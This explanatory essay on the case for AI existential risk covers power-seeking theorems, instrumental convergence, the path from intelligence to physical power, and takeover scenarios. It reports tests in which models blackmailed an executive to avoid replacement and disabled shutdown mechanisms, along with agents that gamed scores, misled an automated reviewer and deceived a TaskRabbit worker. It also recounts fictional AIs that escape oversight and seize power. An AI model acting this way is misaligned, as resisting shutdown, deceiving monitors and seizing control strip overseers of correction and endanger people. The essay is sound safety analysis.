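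In reward misspecification, the developers reward the wrong thing. Researchers wanted a system to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for points, so it learned to steer in circles collecting them. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the system learns something that only works in the situations it trained in. An agent that had to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters. It kept picking them up in places with no monsters, where this was wasted effort. A better scoring rule would have fixed the first problem but not the second, because the agent's score was already correct.

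Both are small mistakes by simple systems. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but doubts that it will be bad enough to matter. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care about something else so much that enough of it would outweigh that loss. He thinks nobody has shown that training goes this badly wrong.

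Thorstad discusses a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours because that is the quickest way to test its drugs. When Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, it refused on the ground that this would cause unnecessary harm. Language models learn a good deal of ordinary moral understanding from text, so developers no longer have to specify human values in one line of code.

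This is a good answer to the cancer story and to the legend of King Midas, which writers on the subject often retell. But GPT-4o was only answering a question. The test shows that the model could tell what people would object to. It is weaker evidence about what an agent will do six hours into a task when a forbidden shortcut would finish it, because the agent could know that people would object and take the shortcut anyway.

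### Why different goals lead to the same means

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with different goals would have reason to seek some of the same things, so the exact goal matters less. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", so even an agent that only fetches coffee has a reason to stay in operation. For most larger goals, an agent would also need money and computers.

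An AI system could have a reason to act against people because they can switch it off and own most of the money and computers. This conflict can arise even if their goals are compatible with the system's. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but each still has a reason to control whatever affects the outcome, and they cannot both control all of it.

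*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) warns that penalising an agent for seeking power during training could backfire. Gaining power often produces useful results, which developers reward, so the agent might learn to seek power discreetly or when nobody is monitoring it closely.

How strong a reason an agent has to acquire resources depends on its goal. An agent that only has to answer one question in the next ten seconds would gain nothing from owning a data centre, and an agent whose goal was to do nothing would need no resources. The worry is mainly about agents with long-term goals, which are the ones companies most want for long projects.

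### Carlsmith's three conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for catastrophe into premises and applied it to systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. A system without this capability might still resist shutdown, but people would deal with it as they deal with an ordinary computer virus.

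Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make plans in pursuit of objectives, and carrying them out. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any chemist is highly capable, but it doesn't plan, so staying in operation is of no use to it.

A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. A chess program plans very well but lacks this awareness, because it models only the game and not the possibility of being switched off. A system with all three properties could work out that shutdown would ruin its plan, devise a way to prevent it and perhaps succeed.

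Eric Drexler, who writes about future technologies, argued in 2019 that people could and should build very advanced AI without goals of this kind. Carlsmith thinks developers have incentives to build AI with such goals, because a system that competently pursues goals is better at complicated work. Even if developers did not build goals in deliberately, training a system on such work might produce them. Drexler may be right about what is possible, but Carlsmith better predicted what people would choose to build, since companies now sell agents that plan and act for hours.

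### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Many people suspect that fears of AI acting against us just project human ambition onto machines. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales in which AI develops a will to survive "say more about us than they do about language models". Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) had tried to settle the matter mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They described an agent's world as a set of states with possible moves between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy chooses moves that collect as much reward as possible. The researchers asked whether some moves are optimal for most reward functions.

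A very small decision tree shows the idea:

- The agent accepts shutdown and ends in state A for good.
- The agent stays on and then chooses between two states:
  - state B, for good;
  - state C, for good.

Suppose the agent cares only about its final state. It can reach A by accepting shutdown, or B or C by staying on. Of the six ways to rank these states, two put A first, so the agent accepts shutdown, and four put B or C first, so it stays on. If the agent can reach n final states by staying on, the share of rankings that favour staying on is n/(n + 1), which is 99% when n is 99.

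The proof takes any ranking that favours shutdown and swaps A and B. The new ranking favours staying on, so every goal that favours shutdown has a partner that favours staying on. The rankings with C on top are unpaired, and they favour staying on too. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for worlds in which one set of options contains a copy of another. When they write that "most" goals favour a move, they mean most of the versions they get by shuffling which state earns which reward.

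They also define power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. E is the average over reward functions, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how heavily the agent weighs later rewards. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can still choose between B and C has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

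If γ is 0, the agent cares only about its next step, and if its rewards are random, shutting down is as likely to be best as staying on. The general result about shutdown covers agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future, which is the mathematical counterpart of a long-term goal. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best for such an agent to avoid being killed by the ghosts straight away, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's own score. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results beyond perfectly optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions.

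The theorems do not project human motives onto AI, since nothing in the proof depends on human psychology. But they count all the shuffled goals equally, and developers do not choose goals at random. If a developer trained an agent to rank A first, the agent would shut down and the theorem would still be true. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also write that they do not yet understand formally whether or when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others, and the step from staying on to taking resources from everyone else is a conjecture in their paper.

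### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argued that the leading theorems face five challenges. His 2026 paper explains what the risk argument would need from them, by separating three claims that people often run together:

| Claim | Thorstad's comparison with people |
|---|---|
| Power would help with a wide range of goals | Money would help him with many of his |
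| A wide range of agents would pursue power | Most people sometimes pursue money |
| They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Very few people seek control over all of humanity |

Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for existential catastrophe needs the claim in the bottom row, and he finds that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish it.

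He is right about the gap. The decision tree supports the claim in the top row and, for a perfectly rational agent with only one goal, partly supports the claim in the middle row. But his comparison assumes that AI systems will have something like his scruples, and whether training reliably produces scruples is disputed. Even among people, some have tried to conquer everything within reach, and other people's resistance did more to stop them than their own fairness.

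Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. He proves in a more general setting, with decision trees and arbitrary goals, that power is useful for most goals. He also proves that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power unless we know its goals. For example, whether a large fortune or a small army gives an agent more power depends on what it wants to do. This limit matters less as an agent gets close to absolute power, because an option that allows almost any outcome is better than the alternatives for almost any goal.

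Instrumental convergence predicts most about systems that could take over and least about the systems that researchers can test today. That makes it harder to dismiss the charge that believers have made their theory untestable. Arepo, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026), arguing that the concept is too vague to have made meaningful predictions and that, on the best reading, its predictions are poor. "Incoherent" is too strong, because Tarsney's definitions are precise, but Tarsney also concludes that the thesis may have limited predictive use.

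Carlsmith has put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, but argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), against Yudkowsky and Soares, that an AI system with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. On this view, developers can get some of the system's values wrong as long as it behaves safely in any situation where it could successfully take power. That behaviour is hard to test, because developers can hardly create such a situation for real.

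### Does an AI system have to want anything?

In an unpublished conversation with Yudkowsky recorded in January 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers mainly argued that an AI system could kill us all on purpose only if it had wants, and he doubted that it had any. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now puts his old arguments in "layer 1", his name for the objections that occur to people when they first think about a subject and that already have standard replies.

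The standard reply is that goal-directed behaviour is enough for an AI to act against people. Gowers now uses "want" to mean only "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", and he puts the probability that AI has wants in this sense at "basically 100%". Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* quotes these remarks and compares them with the way people say that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in, without first settling what it feels. A chess program likewise defends its queen without being afraid of losing it. Gowers's evidence includes the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents that OpenAI had trained to be persistent kept looking for ways to pass impossible test tasks.

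In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) agrees that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but argues that these come from outside, while living things have purposes of their own. He sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could come to have their own too, and thinks people can still choose whether to develop them in that direction. His distinction matters for the ethics of AI, but it doesn't remove the danger. An agent told to fetch coffee still has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it couldn't fetch the coffee afterwards.

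An AI system can easily have wants under Gowers's definition, so having them proves little about whether it is dangerous. The boat that circled for points wanted points in his sense, but it endangered nobody. Gowers treats the chance that AI has wants separately from the chance that it wants to kill us, and being nearly certain that it has wants does not settle whether it wants to kill us.

### What happened in tests

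*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rated the theoretical case for power-seeking as relatively strong but the empirical evidence as weak, with no convincing real-world example. It also warned that language models might express a desire for power merely because they were trained on similar text. Researchers have since run many more tests.

The best known is a blackmail test in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), which covered 16 models from several companies. In the main scenario, a model handled email for a fictional firm and had a harmless business goal. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that the blackmail was unethical,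 then went ahead. Like GPT-4o in Thorstad's test, they could identify what people would object to.

Critics rightly called the setting contrived. Lynch and colleagues had closed off the gentler options and put the affair right next to the threat of replacement, so a model trained on a lot of fiction might take the affair as a cue for blackmail. They concede this, and they knew of no such case in real use. Their figures are rates for a model with few other options, not estimates of the chance that an office assistant will turn to blackmail. A weaker objection is that the models may have guessed that it was a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of trials when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, against 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. If those statements reflect how the model interpreted the situation, tests may understate bad behaviour.

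In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether AI models would allow themselves to be shut down. They gave 13 models simple problems to solve and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism so they could finish. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, some models did so in up to 97% of trials.

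Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had investigated an earlier version of this experiment and found a less alarming cause. The models had two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which came first. When the researchers spelled out that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in all three models they tried. That is strong evidence against a drive to survive, at least in those models. They kept the computer running because they had work to finish, which still fits the coffee argument quite well, because that argument doesn't depend on a drive to survive.

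Neither objection applies as easily to agents that misbehave while doing real work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods for other models, and checked whether the agents cheated. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent only resubmitted the same method in case chance gave it a higher score. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its plan. One wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough.

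These agents were competing for a score, and some knowingly broke rules to improve it, though nobody had planted a temptation to do so. The cheating was rare and minor. Only one cheating entry reached the top three in its contest, and that entry was a lucky rerun. The monitor that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed some. This is good evidence that training can leave an agent pursuing its score against its developers' wishes, but it falls far short of what the bottom row of Thorstad's table describes.

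### Can developers correct it?

In Chen and colleagues' study, agents tried to fix such failures and did rather well. The researchers chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, reward hacking, agreeing with users' mistakes to flatter them, and taking harmful or covert actions for an unnecessary advantage. For each failure, a team of five agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour and studied the score before trying again. The scoring system disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

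For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's result on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could keep revising their methods and the people could not.

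In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours of this work, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This result bears on the long-term argument, which often assumes that weaker systems cannot help correct stronger ones.

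But the method reduced these failures without eliminating them. Chen and colleagues measure progress as the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, so a model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap. In single runs on flattery, the full set-up closed only 23% to 29% of it. They also did not check whether the gains survive heavy further training on other tasks. Most importantly, the agents need a test to improve against. The researchers name unknown and rare failures as a weakness of the method, and an attempt to take power that appears only when it could succeed would be both. They expect harder failures to appear in tasks that last for days, where every experiment is slow, so fixing failures might not keep pace with growing capability.

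The evidence so far partly supports the idea that an AI system would act against people. Training produces systems that sometimes deceive people or break rules to reach a goal, and developers can reduce this behaviour when they can measure it. Nobody has observed a system seeking power on the scale that the argument for existential risk requires, but no current method could rule it out.

### Danger without a hostile system

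Some people who worry about AI think this dispute gets too much weight. The argument does not depend on AI systems hating people, and a catastrophe may not even require a system that disobeys. Bales and colleagues mention that people might give an AI system power-seeking goals on purpose, in which case it would not matter whether such goals arise by themselves.

A machine and its user can also meet Carlsmith's three conditions together. A person or an organisation can do the planning and understand what power is for, while the AI system supplies only the capability. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, had no goals or understanding of its own; those came from the people who built and aimed it. Swoboda and colleagues treat accidents and deliberate misuse as a separate pathway to extinction because neither requires an AI system to have goals that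 conflict with ours.

Societies already use police, treaties and export controls to keep people from misusing dangerous tools, and these help with AI too. A human plotter also has weaknesses that software lacks, since one person can direct only so many systems and has to sleep. But deliberate misuse requires less of the technology than a system acting on its own motives, so it could become possible sooner. It would also remain a risk even if the problem of motive were completely solved. If developers learned to build systems that always do what their users want, no system would resist being switched off, but a junta could also rely on its systems completely.

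## How would intelligence become power over the physical world?

An AI system can change the physical world only by getting machines or people to do things, whether it acts on its own motives or on the orders of someone planning harm. Of the links between capable systems and catastrophe, critics most often say this one is missing. They point out that being clever does not give anyone money, land, soldiers or permission.

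People who doubt that intelligence readily becomes power have a good example in the Manhattan Project. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 other scientists on the project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first publishing terms and giving it the chance to surrender. The petition never reached him. The scientists understood the weapon better than almost anyone in the government, but they had no say in how it was used.

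Part of the disagreement comes from how people define intelligence. Many people in AI define it as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that when he gave this definition, someone replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. If intelligence already includes power, there is no need to explain how an intelligent system gains it. The question of how intelligence becomes power only makes sense if we distinguish a system's skill at tasks from what it can get done when others resist.

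### What a clever system would still lack

Suppose an AI system has designed a much better battery. To make it, the system needs resources, such as lithium and a factory. It also needs somebody to give it a login to the factory's machines, and suppliers, inspectors and staff to cooperate. All this takes time, especially testing, because engineers have to charge and drain a battery thousands of times to learn how long it lasts. A more intelligent system might need fewer attempts, but it would still have to get the lithium and the login.

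In an article for the Australian Human Rights Institute, Toby Walsh objects that Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, in which a superintelligence designed to make paperclips turns the whole planet into them, confuses intelligence with power. He argues that the factories would need planning permission, interest groups would fight them in court, and activists would block the bulldozers. Walsh is right that such obstacles slow even very able people, and they would slow an AI system that had to act in public and within the law. But a court can hold up a factory much more easily than an invasion, so people who expect a takeover have to explain how a system that needs permits at first would become able to ignore them.

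In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their account of AI's future on the slow steps between a capability and its effects. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term allows for large effects. They separate inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products, and they argue that each stage has its own speed limit. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention, an AI code editor as a product, and individuals making simple apps as early adoption.

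Electricity took a similar course. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little until they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors, a change that took about forty years. Products can also perform worse than expected in use. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that a program meant to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two thirds of the cases. Hundreds of American hospitals had already installed it.

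Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades. They also deny that more capable AI automatically has more power. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish thinks one of their diagrams shows the central disagreement. People who fear superintelligence think capable systems will more or less inevitably gain power, so they focus on controlling very powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think people decide how much power a capable system gets, through institutions, incentives and regulation.

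One reply, which dkalish also mentions, is that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China will overcome many obstacles. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens offers another, that gradual early effects would not show that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities, so someone could accept their median and still put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten.

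Nineteen months later the pair restated their position with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than progress in capability does. But they now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they ask whether bottlenecks can be reduced. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for instance, they want to know whether regulators could make the trials faster. This is a better argument than the earlier one, but less comforting for anybody worried about a takeover. The institutions that would delay an AI system's harmful plans also delay its useful ones, so people who want the useful ones will try to speed those institutions up.

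### Many copies of one worker

Four mechanisms might get an AI system past these obstacles, and the simplest is sheer numbers. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in the 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that systems only about as capable as people could defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system would already have enough computers to run several hundred million copies for a year.

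The number of copies that the computing power used for training could run is N = C / (r × t), where C is the number of operations that training takes, r is the number of operations per second that one copy needs, and t is the number of seconds the copies run. Karnofsky drew on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the cost of human-level AI partly from the computing power of the brain. If C is 10³⁰ and r is 10¹⁴, which are round numbers in the range she considered, then roughly 320 million copies could run for a year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds), close to the population of the United States.

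If each copy needs ten times as much computing as Karnofsky assumed, his estimate falls to 32 million copies. He also had to assume that the copies do human work as well as humans do, that they cooperate, and that the computers stay on. Because the copies share the same faults, a trick that fools one will probably fool them all.

In 2026 a much smaller version of this happened. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found the company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them worked throughout, that adds up to 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen, so people disagree about how much the agents did unaided. Either way, a company can now direct thousands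 of copies at a single problem and get an answer that mathematicians had sought for generations.

The agents did this on OpenAI's computers, with OpenAI's permission, and a computer could check their proof. They didn't need a supplier to deliver anything or a stranger to trust them. Ten thousand brilliant mathematicians locked in a hall would have had the same sort of success without gaining any more control over the hall.

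### Money, hired help and open doors

An AI system without a body could pay people to do physical work for it. Gang leaders have run drug businesses from prison by telephone, and an AI agent can likewise send messages and money. In a 2023 test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a visual puzzle that keeps bots out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had poor eyesight. Researchers had helped the model with parts of the task, and solving a puzzle is much easier than building a factory. But the worker completed the job without knowing that the request came from an AI.

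A government at war can hide the purpose of an enormous project from most of the people working on it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know they were making a bomb. This partly answers the objection that a large project needs many people, any of whom might talk. But those workers trusted their employer, which spent about two billion dollars of public money. An AI system attempting the same would first have to obtain the money or get a government to act for it.

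A small force can grow much faster by gaining allies than by hiring people. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital two years later, with tens of thousands of the Aztecs' enemies fighting beside him. Daniel Kokotajlo used this case in 2020 to argue that a small group with moderate advantages can take over a much larger society. However, smallpox had killed many of the defenders, and Cortés could meet his allies in person and lead them into battle. The conquest is good evidence that a clever outsider can exploit other people's quarrels, but weaker evidence that software could do the same.

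An AI system may not need to buy access or get it by trickery, because people give agents access that makes them useful. An assistant that can answer a company's email and pay its invoices saves much more time than one that can only read the email. Competition also leads people to give agents more access. In Newport's account of the Hugging Face attacks, for example, OpenAI took an ordinary kind of agent, added dangerous features and removed restrictions because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test. Newport presents this as negligence, and he stresses that millions of software developers use such agents every day with few problems.

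Most access of this kind is narrow. An agent that pays a firm's invoices cannot move the firm's headquarters, and the owner can cancel the agent's password if somebody sees a reason to. But permissions add up across thousands of firms that use the same model, and no single firm can see the total.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The statistician Irving John Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, which would then design better ones still. People now call this recursive self-improvement. A system that improved this way might become far more capable before governments or rivals had adapted. A company that used AI systems to do this research would also have to give them access to its most valuable computers.

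Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how hard the next discovery is to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe this with r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires, so progress accelerates even with the same chips. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow AI researchers down, however good their ideas are.

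METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures one part of this using a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software, now double about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and on new, harder tasks public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend held, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to 2,000, roughly a year of full-time work, in about 22 more months.

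The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human testers were faster or slower than average by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could really be 12 or 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

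AI models do much worse on tasks without a checkable answer. Reinforcement learning works best where something can score each attempt quickly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. These results matter for power because few of the decisions involved in running a company or winning over a general can be checked automatically.

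Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons with figures from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, he finds that estimates based on METR's work are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam says the gap is widening. Real tasks are messier than test tasks, so a horizon of several days in a test may correspond to a few hours in an office.

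Yet AI does seem to be speeding up research in at least one company. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It found that AI had probably caused most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase. Outsiders cannot check much of the basis for these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

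This assessment changed the minds of some professional forecasters. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had a model that gave at most a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times as early as November 2026, but METR's figures implied that this had happened. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

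Newport denies that current methods lead anywhere near this. He adds that many of AI's most impressive systems, such as those that drive cars or study proteins, have very little to do with language models. His complaint that talk of self-improvement skips the technical details is less fair now than it was in September, because METR has since measured a speed-up at a working company.

The forecasters' model is also a weak basis for dates, even after their corrections, because its predictions were so far off within three months. Their biggest single piece of evidence is a report missing its most informative parts. The loop may slow at a crucial step, choosing what to research, because that work is open-ended rather than verifiable. The evidence makes Newport's confidence hard to defend, but it does not justify confidence in 2027 either.

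### Two written routes

Two well-known stories combine these mechanisms. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on mathematical problems overnight, using a vast number of chips. Sable works out that it could do better without Galvanic's control and conceals this. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is about a company called OpenBrain, whose models take over more and more of its research. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, but in one of the two endings the company carries on because China is close behind, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4.

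| What the AI gains | How Sable gains it | How OpenBrain's AI gains it in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Access | It smuggles a copy of itself onto computers that Galvanic does not watch | OpenBrain lets it run the research, and the government then takes it on as an adviser |
| Labour | It steals and earns money, then pays, persuades or blackmails people | It has its own copies, and officials and firms follow its advice |
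| Physical production | It spreads a disease, and the survivors build robots to replace lost workers | The government sets up special zones where converted car factories make robots |

The access steps are the most believable, since agents have already left a test environment and entered another company's systems. *AI 2027* requires even less of its AIs, because OpenBrain and the government give them all the access they need. Government support is also the scenario's answer to Walsh. Legal challenges to the robot factories don't last long, because a government that fears losing to China has exempted the factories from the usual rules.

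Sable has more difficulty with labour than OpenBrain's AI does. It has to recruit people in secret, some of them in biology laboratories, and rely on helpers who do not know the aim to carry out difficult experiments correctly. A model can plan an experiment in seconds, but cells take time to grow, and a failed experiment means starting again. OpenBrain's AI can openly use the workforce of a superpower. It has to deceive only a few well-placed people about what it wants, while everyone else does their job as usual.

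Reviewers have objected to different steps. Alexander admired Yudkowsky and Soares's book but disliked how heavily their story relies on a sudden leap in ability from a new technique. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that they hardly defend such a leap. The story needs one because Sable has to be far ahead of every other AI system and the people watching it. Gary Marcus doubts the extinction at the end of the book. He objects to a much earlier step in *AI 2027*, because he did not expect current methods to produce such systems by 2027.

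So far the research part of *AI 2027* has held up better than Marcus expected. Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote the scenario, calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario's timeline. There is no comparable evidence for the later part, since no government has handed its factories to an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow institutions also applies most strongly to that part. Even with full government backing in the Second World War, Ford took about three years from breaking ground at its Willow Run plant in Michigan to reach a rate of one bomber an hour. *AI 2027* allows roughly a year for an AI to direct the conversion of car factories and reach a rate of a million robots a month.

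### Work that still needs hands

Robots are improving, though from a much lower level than software agents. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is good enough to be useful when people are there to correct failures. If 96% is the chance of success for each part, a robot working alone would handle 20 parts in a row without a failure only about 44% of the time (0.96²⁰).

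General-purpose language models can drive robots too, but less reliably. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave several of them control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A simulation leaves out worn joints, greasy floors and much else a real robot has to deal with. But nobody designed these models mainly to move a body, so it is remarkable that one succeeded more than half the time.

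Packing parts on a line that people built and maintain is also a small fraction of the work robots would have to do before an AI system could manage without people. Chips wear out, and replacing them takes mines, chemical plants, a handful of extremely complex factories and the power stations that supply them, all of which people repair. Robots would have to do nearly all of this work, including making more robots.

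An AI system could have considerable power long before it could do without human workers, as rulers who depend on farmers and soldiers do. But it would have to keep enough people working for it, willingly or not, and they might strike, sabotage the machines or leave. A system that understood this dependence would have a good reason to seem helpful until it needed people less.

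## Would people notice and stop it?

People have a chance to stop an AI system as long as it depends on them. To stop it, they have to detect what it is doing, recognise that it is dangerous, decide to act, and be able to act. A takeover therefore also requires people to fail at one or more of these tasks.

Engineers in industries where accidents kill people have studied such failures for decades. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply one of the engineers' methods to AI. (The first author is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett who drew a fault tree for superintelligence.) The method treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which can be a machine or a team of people, keeps a process within limits, and an accident becomes possible when the process goes outside them. Barrett and colleagues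 take the parts of this control loop in turn and ask how each could fail when the system contains AI. The four tasks correspond to parts of the loop:

| Task | Part of the loop | In a heated house | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensor | The thermometer | Tests and monitoring software |
| Recognise | Model of the process | The assumption that the thermometer shows how warm the house is | What staff believe the AI system can do |
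| Decide | Control rule | "Turn the boiler on below 19°C" | Rules about when to pause a system |
| Act | Actuator | The boiler's switch | The means to stop the system |

Control can fail even if every part works. A thermostat in a sunny hallway measures the hallway correctly and turns off the boiler as designed, while the bedrooms get cold. Barrett and colleagues warn that an AI system could run exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. Control can also fail because a correct order arrives too late to help.

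Their study covers simple systems with a single controller. It leaves out groups of agents and AI that changes its own training, and they call it an open question whether the method applies to superintelligence. People worry most about these cases, so the study is more useful as a checklist for today's companies than as evidence about a takeover.

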